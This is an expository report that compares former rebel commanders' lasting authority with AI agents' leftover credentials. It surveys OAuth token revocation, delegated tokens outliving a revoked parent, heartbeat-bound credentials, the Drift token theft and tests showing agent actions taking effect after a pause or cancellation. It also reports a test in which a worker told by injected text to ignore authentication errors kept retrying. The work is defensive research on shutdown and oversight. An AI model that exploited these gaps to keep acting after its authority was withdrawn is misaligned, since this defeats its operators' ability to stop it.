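Themnér's 2011 book compares groups of ex-combatants in the Republic of Congo and Sierra Leone and finds that violence depended on their access to elites and mid-level intermediaries. In Shesterinina's account of the argument, elites supply the money and former mid-level commanders bring in the fighters. A network may stay inactive for years if no elite patron is willing to fund it, and a willing patron may still not know whom to contact without a former commander's help.

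This fits the long peace in Mozambique and the two calls to fight in Côte d'Ivoire better than a theory based on networks alone does. It also implies that a commander's position is precarious. Saddam could recruit men while he appeared to have funding, and he died when the pay didn't arrive.

*Ex-Rebel Authority after Civil War*, by Piccolino, Martin and Speight, classifies the authority of former rebel commanders in Côte d'Ivoire by their ties to the civilians they ruled during the war and to national leaders afterwards. The combination of ties affects how long a commander's authority lasts and whether he provides services to local people. A commander with allies in government may have more to give his followers, but he also has more to lose by fighting the government.

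Shesterinina warns against treating mid-level commanders as a single group. Some lead fewer than five fighters and others several hundred. The study used life histories of former FARC commanders and 44 interviews with officials, security personnel, experts and representatives of international organisations. It proposes a provisional typology based on whether someone rose through the ranks, controlled troops and territory, and had political, social, military or financial duties. A political organiser may be well placed to help build a party. Someone who ran finances may know traffickers who could fund a dissident group, and a military commander may be more useful as an intermediary for elites who want fighters.

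Researchers have found mid-level commanders both leading and wrecking peace processes, and Shesterinina's typology suggests this may be because the commanders they studied did different jobs during the war. The typology cannot predict what a particular commander will do, and Shesterinina does not offer it for that purpose.

### Whether to break command structures or use them

The Colombian crime studies seem to support breaking wartime ties. They link both commanders and comrades to reoffending, and Fundación Ideas para la Paz ranks removing ex-combatant networks among the most effective changes. The UN's 2014 guidance also listed breaking down command structures as an aim.

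Yet Daly, Paler and Samii, three of the researchers behind the survey, advised against trying to dissolve these ties in the FARC. They wrote in Good Authority that FARC leaders would not accept the dismantling of their networks, that fighters would not easily give up their loyalties, and that the attempt could lead to remilitarisation. They proposed winning the commanders' confidence and giving them legitimate political and social roles, in the hope that their followers would come with them. Their statistical model did not account for the resistance a government might provoke by trying to remove the ties.

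In a 2022 article in *International Peacekeeping*, Sharif argues that breaking up command structures can do direct harm when a group demobilizes together. Fighters who had learnt their roles in a military hierarchy struggled to find new ones without it. Mid-level commanders could help by allocating tasks and managing relations with local civilians.

The evidence comes from 24 camps where former FARC members lived after the 2016 peace agreement. After thirty months, an average of 52 per cent of the ex-combatants were still there, ranging from 24 to 88 per cent across the camps. Significantly more residents stayed in camps with a mid-level commander than in camps without one (p = 0.03), and the camps with a commander also scored higher on economic viability. The two groups did not differ significantly in government funding or international support, so funding probably does not explain the difference.

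But leaving a camp is a poor measure of failure. Ex-combatants were free to go, and many left for ordinary reasons, such as joining their families or looking for work. Sharif notes that there are no credible figures for how many of those who left joined dissidents or criminal groups. The study covered only 24 camps, too few to separate the commander's influence from other differences using regression. Commanders may also have preferred to stay in camps that were already doing well. Sharif relies more on interviews than on these comparisons, and the interviews give a plausible account of how a commander could hold a community together.

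The two sides partly measure different things. The crime studies count offences, Sharif counts people who stay in a camp, and Cardenas and colleagues count blocs that rearmed. All three sets of results could be right, since comrades might draw each other into smuggling while their commander keeps the unit from going back to war. The groups also differed. Money was essential to paramilitary recruitment, whereas the FARC had a political programme and planned to reintegrate collectively.

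The UN's commander incentive programmes also try to use commanders' influence. One reason to treat mid-level commanders separately, according to Shesterinina, is that peace agreements often give them the same benefits as ordinary fighters, and some commanders turn to violence because they feel poorly compensated.

An incentive programme could also strengthen the tie that made a commander dangerous. If he receives a business grant and hires his former fighters, they depend on him for wages as well as for old favours. This can go wrong even without a return to war. Juan's organisation in Medellín, for example, laundered its illegal wealth, gained local government posts and went on dominating poor neighbourhoods, where it also gained a monopoly of social work. Paying commanders personally and supporting their fighters separately would at least avoid making the fighters more dependent.

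Käihkö objects on moral grounds to supporting networks whose members may have committed serious abuses. Käihkö's practical objection is that a programme for former commanders, if it came long after a war, could revive followings that had already faded. None of these studies compares commanders who received incentives with similar commanders who did not, so the case for the programmes depends more on reasoning about motives than on results.

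### What the choice of cases hides

Each study could observe only some of the people who had passed through demobilization.

| Study | People or groups studied | Outcome | What the design leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themnér and Karlén | Two networks around former commanders in Liberia | Strength of ties | Commanders whose men had drifted away |
| Wiegink | Renamo veterans in Maringue | Social ties in daily life | Veterans who settled elsewhere |
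| Daly | Colombian paramilitary groups, including those that dissolved | Dissolution, political survival or return to war | Groups in other kinds of conflict |
| Fundación Ideas para la Paz | 1,158 Colombian ex-combatants | Crime and vulnerability to recruitment | People outside the reintegration system |
| *Peer effects and recidivism* | More than 16,000 former paramilitaries | Arrests | Crimes that led to no arrest |
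| Sharif | 24 FARC camps | Share of residents who stayed | What happened to those who left |

The problem is greatest in the network studies. A researcher who defines a network as a commander and the men he still meets regularly will exclude every commander whose men have stopped meeting him. Fieldwork for a book on former Liberian rebels took one or two months a year from 2009 to 2013, and the researcher returned to the same network each time (Swedish Defence University, 2020). Years of contact can win people's trust and reveal how they see themselves, and the researcher found that being a fighter was only one of their many identities. But the researcher could not have kept returning to a network that had broken up by 2010.

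Relying on introductions can also make wartime ties seem more lasting than they are. Early in Käihkö's fieldwork, local research assistants introduced many men as "generals" who turned out to be recruiters and had never commanded forces in battle. Someone who takes the title at face value may mistake an employer with a network of casual labour for a wartime chain of command. Introductions are also much less likely to lead to someone like Camilo, who moved to Bogotá and lost touch with everyone.

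Daly's work on both Camilo's group and Felipe's, together with the fieldwork in Maringue, suggests that ties last best where former fighters live near each other and still need each other's help. A commander keeps his place in such a network if he can offer work or protection. Violence usually requires something more, such as a patron with money, a rival moving into the area or a realistic chance of being on the winning side.

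About half of Colombia's paramilitary blocs remilitarised, yet the survey of former paramilitaries and guerrillas classed 76 per cent of them as not having reoffended. These figures are compatible because a commander can rebuild an armed group with a minority of his old fighters and some new recruits. Neither figure measures how many discharged fighters would still obey a former commander. To estimate that, researchers would have to pick names at random from a demobilization register, trace those people, and ask when a former commander last told them to do something and whether they did it.

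## Revoking an agent's credentials

An organisation can usually withdraw a retired agent's token, just as an army can take away a rank. Anyone holding the token can check in seconds whether it still works by presenting it to the service, whereas finding out whether a discharged fighter would still obey his old commander takes months of fieldwork. How quickly and fully a withdrawal takes effect depends on how services check credentials and on what the agent passed to others before it lost its token.

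### How an agent gets and uses a token

Agents usually get access to services through OAuth, a family of standards that lets a program act for someone without knowing that person's password. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) explains that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely adopted standard for connecting models to tools, is built on OAuth. In the July 2026 MCP specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the agent's software is the client, the service it uses is the resource server, and an authorization server, or issuer, supplies the tokens.

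At the pump company, the buyer signs in to the issuer and approves a list of permissions, such as viewing stock levels and placing orders up to €2,000. The issuer records this approval, called an authorization grant, and sends the agent's software two strings of characters. One is the access token, which the software shows to the ordering system. It often expires within an hour. The other is the refresh token, which the software shows only to the issuer, to get a new access token when the old one expires. A refresh token can last for months.

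When the model requests an order, the harness attaches the access token and sends the request to the ordering system. That system checks that the token is valid and covers the request before placing the order. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which the system accepts from anyone who presents them, as a cinema accepts a ticket.

The purchasing agent runs at two in the morning, when the buyer is asleep, so it depends on the refresh token to get new access tokens. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, expects refresh tokens to become particularly important because agents may keep working long after a user has left. An administrator who wants to stop the agent therefore has to find the refresh token as well as the access token.

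### What OAuth revocation cancels

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out the standard procedure. The client sends the issuer the token it wants to cancel, with proof of its identity. The issuer checks that the token belongs to that client and invalidates it.

The standard requires issuers to support revocation for refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. Cancelling a refresh token should also cancel the access tokens from the same grant, if the issuer can revoke access tokens. An issuer that cancels an access token may choose whether to cancel the refresh token too. If it doesn't, the agent's software can use the refresh token to get a new access token and keep running.

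Services differ in which tokens an administrator can revoke. According to *Token Revocation*, from the cloud printing service ezeep, nobody can revoke an access token, and one may stay valid for up to an hour after the refresh token is revoked. The documentation forbids clients to use the access token during that hour, but a client that ignores the rule can still use it. At Resend, an email service, revoking the refresh token stops every token issued under the same grant, according to *Revoke Token*. Other grants are unaffected. If a user approved an agent several times, an administrator must revoke each grant separately, according to Ping Identity's */oauth2/token/revoke*. This is one reason deprovisioning has to cover an agent's whole identity.

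An auditor should not accept the issuer's success code as proof that an agent has lost its access. Lodderstedt and colleagues specify the same code for a token that the issuer has just cancelled and for one that was never valid. If an administrator's script sends a mistyped token, it gets a success code while the real token goes on working. Using the same code for both cases is harmless when a client is only discarding a token it no longer needs.

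A token is also only one of the things that can hold or exercise an agent's authority after the agent stops. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that a token may already have been used to create another token or to start a job that never checks the original token again.

### Asking the issuer or checking the signature

One of the main ways an ordering system can check a token is to send it to the issuer each time and ask whether it is still active. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardised this procedure. Once the issuer has revoked the token, the next query returns it as inactive and the system refuses the order. If the system saves each answer for five minutes to reduce traffic, it may keep accepting a revoked token for up to five minutes.

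The alternative is a self-contained token, which includes the permissions, an expiry time and the issuer's digital signature. The ordering system verifies the signature with a public key it already has and compares the expiry time with its own clock. It doesn't contact any other system, so it cannot detect a revocation. If the issuer revokes a token at 2:15 that expires at 3:00, the ordering system will accept it until 3:00.

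A service that checks each token with its issuer can act on a revocation sooner, but each request takes longer. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), a design proposal, treats this as a basic trade-off. It describes withdrawing a purely offline token as extremely hard or even impossible, while any online check delays the transaction. A service could follow the chain of parent tokens back to the start to respect a revocation at any level, but the delay would grow with the length of the chain. When the issuer is unreachable, the service must either refuse everyone or accept tokens it cannot check.

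Another option is to send the revocation to the agent's side. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a token that works only with a private key in secure hardware. A revocation signal from the organisation's identity system destroys that key. This avoids a query for every request, but the revocation fails if the signal doesn't arrive.

Software can also do more with an hour of leftover access than a person can. An agent that places one order a minute could place 60 in that time, and an agent that makes ten calls a second could make 36,000. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) therefore argues for limiting stale authority by the number of operations instead of by time. A limit of 50 operations would stop a fast agent within seconds, but a slow one might keep its old authority for days, so a cautious issuer would also set a time limit.

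### How long delegated authority can last

Delegation can extend an hour of access to several hours. Zhou and Zhang (2026) observe in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that a delegated agent can continue after its parent has changed its plan. Whether the delegated agent also keeps its access depends on how the issuer made its token.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes a common method in which an agent presents its own token to the issuer and receives a new one, often with narrower permissions, for use elsewhere. The exchange happens once and does not tightly link the two tokens. An issuer may choose to cancel the second token when the first is revoked, but the protocol does not generally provide for this.

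Suppose that every token lasts 60 minutes from issue and that nobody checks whether its parent has been revoked. The invoice sub-agent starts its own helper, two levels below the purchasing agent, to send approved payments to the bank. An administrator revokes the purchasing agent's token at 2:15, moments after the issuer renewed it, but does not stop any process.

| Time | Event | Expiry of the newest token |
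|---|---|---|
| 2:15 | The issuer renews the purchasing agent's token, and the administrator revokes it | 3:15 |
| Just before 3:15 | The purchasing agent exchanges its token for one for the invoice sub-agent | 4:15 |
| Just before 4:15 | The invoice sub-agent exchanges its token for one for the payment helper | 5:15 |

The helper can release payments until almost 5:15, three hours after the revocation. For a token lifetime L and a delegation depth d, the worst case is:

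longest remaining authority = (d + 1) × L

With L = 60 minutes and d = 2, that is 180 minutes.

An issuer that refuses to exchange revoked tokens would block the step at 3:15, but the bound would fall only to d × L, or 120 minutes. If the purchasing agent had started the invoice sub-agent just before the revocation, the sub-agent would hold an unrevoked token, which it could exchange just before 3:15 for one that lasted until 4:15.

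A stricter rule is that no derived token may expire later than its parent. Every token in the example would then expire by 3:15, and the bound would be L, or 60 minutes, at any depth. Services can enforce the rule without contacting the issuer, because it depends only on expiry times. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes this rule, as do *Agent Authenticator* and *AIP* (2026), a protocol for recording who delegated what to whom. *AIP* also limits delegation to three levels by default and favours token lifetimes under an hour over building a revocation system. Short lifetimes suit short tasks, but a job that runs all night needs renewals, and each renewal is safe only if something checks that the agent should still have access.

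None of these bounds covers refresh tokens. Jones and colleagues allow an issuer to provide one during an exchange when a client needs access after the original credential is no longer valid. A sub-agent with its own refresh token could keep working until someone found and revoked that token. The (d + 1)L formula also assumes a real limit on depth, since an agent that could keep exchanging its own token for a new one would never lose access.

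### Credentials that need a heartbeat

Very short credential lifetimes would further limit how long a revoked agent could keep using its credentials, but agents would have to contact the issuer constantly. In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, Deochake (2026) instead proposes making a sub-agent's credential depend on regular signals from its parent.

In the recommended setting, the parent signs a short message, the heartbeat, every 10 seconds and sends it to its sub-agents. When a sub-agent makes a request, the service sends it a random number, which the sub-agent signs together with the latest heartbeat. The service checks both signatures and rejects any heartbeat more than 30 seconds old. It needs only its own clock and the parent's public key to do this. An operator can revoke the whole group by stopping the parent's heartbeat, without having to send a message to the sub-agents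 or the services.

The longest time for which a sub-agent can still authenticate is:

maximum heartbeat age + heartbeat interval + clock error

With these settings, a revoked credential can keep working for at most 40 seconds plus any clock error, compared with 3,600 seconds for an hour-long OAuth token, so Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement. The comparison is with a service that waits for tokens to expire. A service that could reach the issuer and checked every token with it might do as well or better.

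Deochake tested the scheme with agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. After the parent stopped, five workers with ordinary tokens made 175 more tool calls in 44.7 seconds. At that rate they would have made about 14,000 in an hour. Five workers with heartbeat-bound credentials made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then no more. The scheme therefore limits the damage but doesn't prevent it, and if those 48 calls were unwanted payments, they would still be a serious problem.

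In another test, a worker received a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors and keep going. The worker kept trying, but all ten attempts failed. Unlike ezeep's ban on using leftover tokens, this protection does not depend on the agent's cooperation.

Deeper hierarchies gave similar results. When Deochake stopped the root of a four-level group of 49 agents, the other 48 lost access within 16 seconds, under that test's 20-second bound. In a three-level test, the lowest agent lost access after 8.16 seconds, slightly over the stated 8-second bound, though Deochake counts it as a pass. The tests ran on one workstation with simulated network faults, so they are weak evidence about agents spread across several regions.

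Legitimate agents also stop if heartbeats fail to arrive for 40 seconds. In a simulation that lost 10 per cent of heartbeats, services wrongly refused 0.15 per cent of requests. If a service's clock runs 30 seconds slow, the 40-second window grows to 70 seconds. Someone who steals the parent's heartbeat key can produce valid heartbeats until the services receive an instruction to reject that key. The window starts only when the operator acts, so it doesn't include the time taken to notice a problem.

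Heartbeats also would not have stopped the purchasing agent after its buyer resigned, because that agent is itself the parent. As long as the nightly job starts the agent, it can send heartbeats that keep both sub-agents authorised, unless the company has tied the agent's own credential to a heartbeat that ends when the buyer leaves.

### Agents with more than one principal

In the examples so far, each agent received its authority from one source. Now suppose the company's maintenance manager has an agent that also uses the quotation sub-agent, which passes some work to a price-checking agent at a logistics firm. The company then retires the purchasing agent.

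Over-revocation occurs if the company's software cuts off everything below the purchasing agent, because the quotation sub-agent and the price checker both lose access although the maintenance manager never withdrew permission. Under-revocation could occur if the maintenance manager had never been involved and the software revoked only the agents in the company's register. The software would miss the price checker, which would keep its access after its only source of authority had gone.

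Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, published in August 2026, offer a rule that avoids both errors. They draw delegations as a graph, in which each agent is a point and each delegation is an arrow, or edge, from giver to receiver. The starting points that services already trust are called roots. An agent has authority as long as at least one unbroken path of valid delegations leads to it from a root. If someone withdraws delegation e from graph G, the agents that should lose authority are:

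T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

Here reach(G) is the set of agents that some root can reach, and the backslash means "except". Software computes which agents have authority before and after the withdrawal, then revokes the credentials of those that have lost it. In the pump company, withdrawing the purchasing agent's delegation to the quotation sub-agent leaves the path through the maintenance manager's agent intact, so both the sub-agent and the price checker keep their access.

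Liu and colleagues derive the design from five requirements:

- A revocation must name the delegation that someone has withdrawn, not a whole agent, credential or subtree.
- An agent with another valid path must stay active.
- An agent with no valid path must lose authority, even if it belongs to another organisation.
- A service must be able to check the result from signed records it already holds.
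- When people withdraw several delegations at once, the software must work out their joint effect.

The last requirement is easy to miss. Suppose the company retires the purchasing agent and the maintenance manager's agent on the same day. Each withdrawal alone would leave the quotation sub-agent with another valid path, so software that handles them separately would leave it off both revocation lists. Merging the lists would then let the sub-agent keep its credentials, although it had no valid path left. Liu and colleagues tested this shortcut on 39,991 sets of withdrawals in randomly generated graphs, and it missed at least one agent in about 21 per cent of the sets.

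They also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input, 20 times each, in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one parent. Across 1,960 single withdrawals, cutting the whole subtree revoked the right agents in only 35.7 per cent of cases, and cutting within one organisation did so in 49.0 per cent. VERA was right every time because its own rule defined the right answer. In the security tests, which are more informative, the system rejected all 760 attempts to use an unauthorised signature or to hide a delegation from the record.

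Liu and colleagues designed the workflows themselves, so these percentages do not measure how often simpler methods fail in ordinary use. The rule also assumes that one valid path is enough. If the company requires both the buyer and a finance officer to approve payments, the withdrawal of either should end the authority, but the rule would preserve it. VERA also does not deliver revocations, so a service that receives one late will continue to act on the revoked authority until then.

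Zhu and Wang warn that a shared agent spared from revocation could keep using the withdrawn authority while appearing to act under its other delegation. They would let the quotation sub-agent continue only after a recorded switch to authority that comes entirely from the maintenance manager.

An organisation may also want to limit a branch before deciding whether to revoke it. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, consider agents whose credentials are still valid after an attacker compromises the agent above them. They propose temporarily narrowing what the affected branch may do, without changing its original grant or any other branch. They support the idea with worked examples but have not tested it on running agents yet.

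### Why the history of grants matters

To decide which agents should lose access when a grant is revoked, an organisation needs to know how each agent got its access, as well as who has access now. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a data export before its organisation revokes a grant to the agent's manager. The export must not go ahead if all the agent's authority came through the manager, but it may if the organisation had also authorised the agent directly. Before the revocation, the list of current permissions is identical in both cases.

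The number of possible histories behind one such list grows quickly with the number of agents. Choi and colleagues prove that for N agents, at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) different situations can let every agent reach exactly the same others through delegation, yet some future revocation would affect these situations differently. For ten agents that is 2^45, or about 35 trillion. Telling them apart takes only 45 bits, so the practical difficulty is making sure that someone records each grant when it happens.

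An agent's own notes are a poor substitute for that record. In the same study, four models had to decide which actions were still allowed in 16 pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair had the same current permissions but opposite correct answers. Given short extracts of the events, each model got both answers right in at most two pairs. When a trusted system also supplied the decision, each got 15 or 16 pairs right. The extracts left out information the models needed, but some models also answered wrongly from notes that contained enough information.

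A sub-agent's old grant can also take effect again if the system keeps it in storage. Choi and colleagues analyse one system that deletes a sub-agent's grant when its parent loses authority and another that keeps it. In the second, restoring the parent's access also reactivates the sub-agents it once authorised, perhaps months later and without anyone deciding to bring them back. Restoring an old backup could have the same effect, and *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) includes a safeguard against reusing old authority after such a rollback.

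### The theft of Drift's tokens

A large test of mass revocation came in August 2025. Companies used Drift, a chat agent made by Salesloft, to talk to potential customers on their websites. Salesloft held OAuth tokens that let it read and update those companies' records in Salesforce, a customer database. Attackers stole the tokens and, according to Google's Threat Intelligence Group, used them to copy data from many Salesforce customers between 8 and 18 August. Google estimated that more than 700 organisations might be affected. Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks were among those that confirmed a breach.

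On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active access and refresh tokens for Drift's connection to Salesforce. This closed that route for every customer at once, which a central issuer can do but a demobilization programme cannot. But Google later reported that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to enter a small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. Google revoked those tokens separately.

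Revocation could not recover what the attackers had already copied. They searched the stolen records for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage company. Customers had sometimes pasted such secrets into support requests. Cancelling Drift's tokens had no effect on these credentials, which came from other issuers. Cloudflare searched the stolen data, found 104 of its own access tokens and replaced them all. Every other affected organisation had to do a similar search, and any secret it missed would remain usable.

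The Drift incident shows how far authority can spread from one agent. It is not an example of an agent carrying on after discharge, because thieves had the tokens and Drift had not been retired. An organisation that retires an agent with access to emails or support records needs to consider any credentials those emails or records contain, as well as those issued to the agent.

### Keys that no issuer can revoke

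Salesloft's customers could ask someone to cancel each exposed credential, but the private key of an ordinary cryptocurrency wallet has no issuer who can cancel it. Anyone who has the key can sign a payment, and the network accepts any payment with a valid signature and sufficient funds. If the purchasing agent paid suppliers from such a wallet, the company could delete the agent's copy of the key, but a copy in a backup or a sub-agent's files would still work.

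The remedy is to move the money to a new wallet before anyone else does. The old key can still sign payments, but the old wallet is empty. If a supplier later sends a refund to the old address, the key controls money again, so the company must watch that address for as long as anyone might pay into it.

The general reason, according to Deochake, is that nobody can revoke a key someone else holds without a way to tell the verifier, the party that checks it. Deochake's own scheme creates sub-agents' keys with a method developed for Bitcoin wallets, yet an operator can make those keys useless in under a minute because services in the scheme demand a fresh heartbeat as well as a signature. Similarly, a cryptocurrency wallet controlled by a program on the network can require a second signature, limit daily spending or let the owner replace the agent's key. The company has to choose that kind of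 wallet before it lets the agent pay anyone, because it cannot add these controls to an ordinary key that has already been copied.

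## Stopping running agents and work already under way

Revoking a token does not recall a request that a service has already accepted. If the purchasing agent orders seals at 2:14 and an administrator revokes its token at 2:15, the supplier may still ship them, because the warehouse staff don't check the token. An organisation stopping an agent also has to deal with the work the agent has already handed to other systems.

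### Four meanings of "stop"

Suppose the invoice sub-agent is halfway through a batch of 30 payments when an administrator decides to stop it. The administrator could do any of four things that people often call "stopping the agent."

The simplest way to stop a running agent is to ask it. The administrator types "stop paying invoices", the harness adds the message to the context, and the model reads it the next time the harness calls the model. The model will probably comply, but nothing forces it to, and any tool it has already called keeps running in the meantime.

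Cancelling the task bypasses the model. The administrator sends a signal to the software doing the work, which stops early only if it checks for the signal and acts on it. In an example from a2akit, a software library for agents, a worker program runs 100 steps of half a second each. A registry records the cancellation, and the worker checks the registry before each step, so a step already under way when the signal arrives still finishes.

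The operating system can kill a process without the program's cooperation, but this stops only what is inside the process. A payment request that has reached the bank, a message waiting in a queue and a helper on another machine all survive. The program also can't clean up before it ends. If it is killed after sending the twelfth payment but before recording it, its replacement may pay the same invoice again.

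Finally, the administrator can block the agent's effects, which are the changes it makes outside itself, such as payments, emails and database updates. If the payment system rejects every request from the sub-agent, the sub-agent can keep running but can't pay anyone. It will still waste money on model calls, so the administrator will probably want to kill it too.

Agent frameworks, the ready-made harnesses that many developers build on, rely heavily on running code to stop itself when asked. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls in two frameworks and MCP, and finds that only killing a process forces work under way to stop. Cancelling a run in AutoGen, an older Microsoft framework, kills the processes that execute code, but some tools and the handling of the current message still run to completion. CrewAI has limits on time and the number of steps, but no stop command.

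Killing one process can also let other work begin. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) describes a coordinator that divides a job among several agents. When the coordinator cancels a subtask, the software kills that subtask's process and lets the tasks waiting for it go ahead. To keep those tasks from running too, the coordinator has to change the plan separately.

### Cancellation in MCP and A2A

MCP has separate procedures for cancelling short requests and long tasks. For a short request, the agent's software notifies the server that the result is no longer needed. Under Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), the server should then stop, but it may ignore the notice if it does not recognise the request, has already finished it or cannot cancel it. Network delays may also make the notice arrive too late.

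For longer work, the server can immediately return a task number that the client uses to check progress. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, which defines this procedure, requires the server to acknowledge a cancellation request but says the server "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task's status may remain "working" after the acknowledgement and later change to "completed".

In the Model Context Protocol (2025) version, cancelling a task returned its final state. Cancelling now returns an empty acknowledgement, so a client has to keep checking to learn what happened. The client may delete everything it holds about the task as soon as it sends the request. An organisation retiring an agent should keep the task numbers, since it may need them to find out whether the work stopped.

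Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard for communication between agents from different organisations, offers no firmer guarantee. Under A2A, the server will try to cancel a task but may fail, for instance because the task has reached a stage where it can no longer be cancelled. Google Cloud's *Method* states that a client using Google's implementation should expect no more updates about a cancelled task. The client therefore could not tell from the lack of updates whether the work had stopped.

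It makes sense to treat cancellation as a request, because the pump company's software cannot tell whether a logistics firm's agent has already booked a lorry, and the firm may need to finish a step to keep its own records consistent. *Cancel task*, from the defence company Anduril, says that Anduril's software immediately cancels any task it has not yet sent to an agent. Once the task has been sent, the agent decides whether cancellation is possible and must explain any refusal.

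Zhu and Wang also consider cooperative cancellation necessary for remote work that may have passed a point of no return, but they object to treating the acknowledgement as proof that the work has stopped.

### What happens when frameworks pause or cancel a run

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks to see whether actions could still take effect after a run was paused, cancelled or timed out. Khan built very small workflows with ordinary functions in place of a model, so the results depended only on the framework. Each function logged when its action took effect. Khan defined failure in advance, and every result was the same in at least three computing environments.

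The tests found four kinds of failure:

- Orphaned work: the framework reports that a run is cancelled, but a tool already in progress completes its action afterwards.
- Survival after a timeout: the framework reports that the deadline has passed, and the action takes effect later.
- Replay: a run pauses for human approval, resumes from the start of the step and repeats an action it had already performed.
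- Sibling effects: a run pauses so that a person can approve one action, but another action in the same step goes ahead during the pause.

| Framework | Orphaned work | Survival after a timeout | Replay | Sibling effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
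| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| CrewAI | Yes | No, but it reports the timeout only after the action | No result | Not applicable, because people review actions afterwards |

Whether cancellation works can depend on details that an administrator never sees. In three of the Python frameworks, a tool that regularly handed back control stopped cleanly when cancelled, but the same tool running in a separate thread still completed its action. In the JavaScript framework LangGraph.js, even a tool that regularly handed back control kept running after the cancellation.

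Some of the frameworks avoid particular failures by design. The OpenAI Agents SDK does not allow a timeout on a tool that it cannot interrupt, which at least keeps developers from relying on a deadline that would not work. The three frameworks that avoided replay save the results of completed work and reuse them when the run resumes.

When a framework holds one action for approval, other actions in the same step may still run, which matters most when they can't be undone. Suppose the purchasing agent asks for approval to pay a supplier and, in the same step, emails the supplier to confirm the order. The framework holds the payment, but the email goes out. If the buyer then rejects the payment, the supplier already has the confirmation. A quicker decision would not help, because the email goes out before the framework gives anyone a chance to reject the payment.

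Khan confirmed in 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows that pausing for approval prevents the next step from starting but does not interrupt the current one. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, and neither did any of the 363 that depended on the approval.

How often this happens depends on whether the model puts both actions in one step. In 1,200 LangGraph runs with four models, an action took effect during the pause in 215 runs, or 18 per cent. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 for 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26, while a DeepSeek model had none. The failure occurred every time a model combined the actions. But Khan chose the three tasks because they were likely to trigger it, and these models are now well behind the best available.

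The problem was rarer on τ-bench, an independent set of retail and airline tasks. Two models mostly made one change at a time there, although GPT-4o combined several changes in 9 of the 52 steps that would have needed approval. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs that required two separate actions, such as releasing software and announcing the release, it issued both together in all 500 runs. How often the failure occurs may therefore depend on the kind of work.

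Khan also found 13 relevant user reports in public bug trackers. Six were about replay, two about cancellation and five about parallel approvals. None of those five described an action going ahead while someone was still deciding, so they support the claim that the barrier is missing but do not document the resulting harm. Bug reports also cannot be used to estimate how common a failure is, since most users never file one.

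### Putting the stop outside the agent

One possible fix is to run agents on Temporal, software that logs each completed step so that a workflow can recover from a crash. When Khan repeated the tests on Temporal, it reused the recorded result of a completed action, which prevented replay, but the other three problems remained. A cancelled action stopped only if it regularly reported back to Temporal, as Temporal's documentation explains.

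Khan's own fix, SoundGate, is a separate program that every external action must pass through before it takes effect. It holds an action while a person decides and blocks it if the person says no. It also detects repeated requests and blocks further actions from a cancelled run. When the same 1,200 runs went through SoundGate, no action took effect during the pause. The check added about a millisecond to each change.

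Because the gate is outside the framework, an orphaned tool can keep running without doing further harm, just as a sub-agent in Deochake's tests could keep trying to log in without a valid heartbeat. But this works only if every external action passes through the gate. If the invoice sub-agent has a second connection to the bank that isn't routed through SoundGate, payments over that connection will continue. The gate also cannot recall an action it admitted before the cancellation.

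### Work that is waiting in a queue

Much of an agent's unfinished work may be waiting in systems that developers designed to survive a crash. A durable queue stores a message until a worker program collects it, so the sender can exit as soon as the queue accepts the message. Scheduled jobs also run without the agent, as do webhooks, through which one service contacts another when a particular event occurs. Killing the agent therefore does not cancel the work it has left in these systems.

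Zhu and Wang use the term "carrier" for anything that can preserve, pass on or use an agent's authority, including tokens, child processes, queued messages, timers, webhooks and reservations.

In their main counterexample, a shutdown appears complete while a carrier remains. In the pump company's version, the purchasing agent reserves 200 seals with a supplier and queues a message telling a remote worker to confirm the reservation. The company then retires the agent. Its shutdown software receives a successful reply to the cancellation request, revokes the agent's token and sees the agent's process exit. A few minutes later, the worker collects the message and confirms the reservation, so the company buys the seals.

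All three observations were correct, but none concerned the queued message. The reply covered only one task, and the process exit covered only one program on one machine. Revoking the token made no difference because the worker did not need it to confirm the reservation. Like the commander's order to meet at the bridge, the message could be carried out without further contact with its sender.

Killing the worker would cause over-revocation if the worker also serves the maintenance manager.

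### Root-scoped quiescence

A system is quiescent when withdrawn authority can no longer cause new effects. Zhu and Wang define a version of quiescence that applies to a single source of authority, or root, such as the buyer's approval. A system can be quiescent for the buyer while dozens of processes continue to work for other people. The buyer's tasks may still be unfinished, and earlier purchases may still stand.

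The protocol begins by retiring the authority in a permanent ledger. Each root has a version number, called an epoch. If the buyer's approval is in epoch 7, one ledger entry retires epoch 7 and moves the root to epoch 8. From then on, nobody can use epoch 7 to issue a token or delegate authority. The entry also freezes a list of the services and channels the shutdown has to cover and a list of the messages already sent under epoch 7. It does not stop those messages, so the worker could still confirm the reservation at this point.

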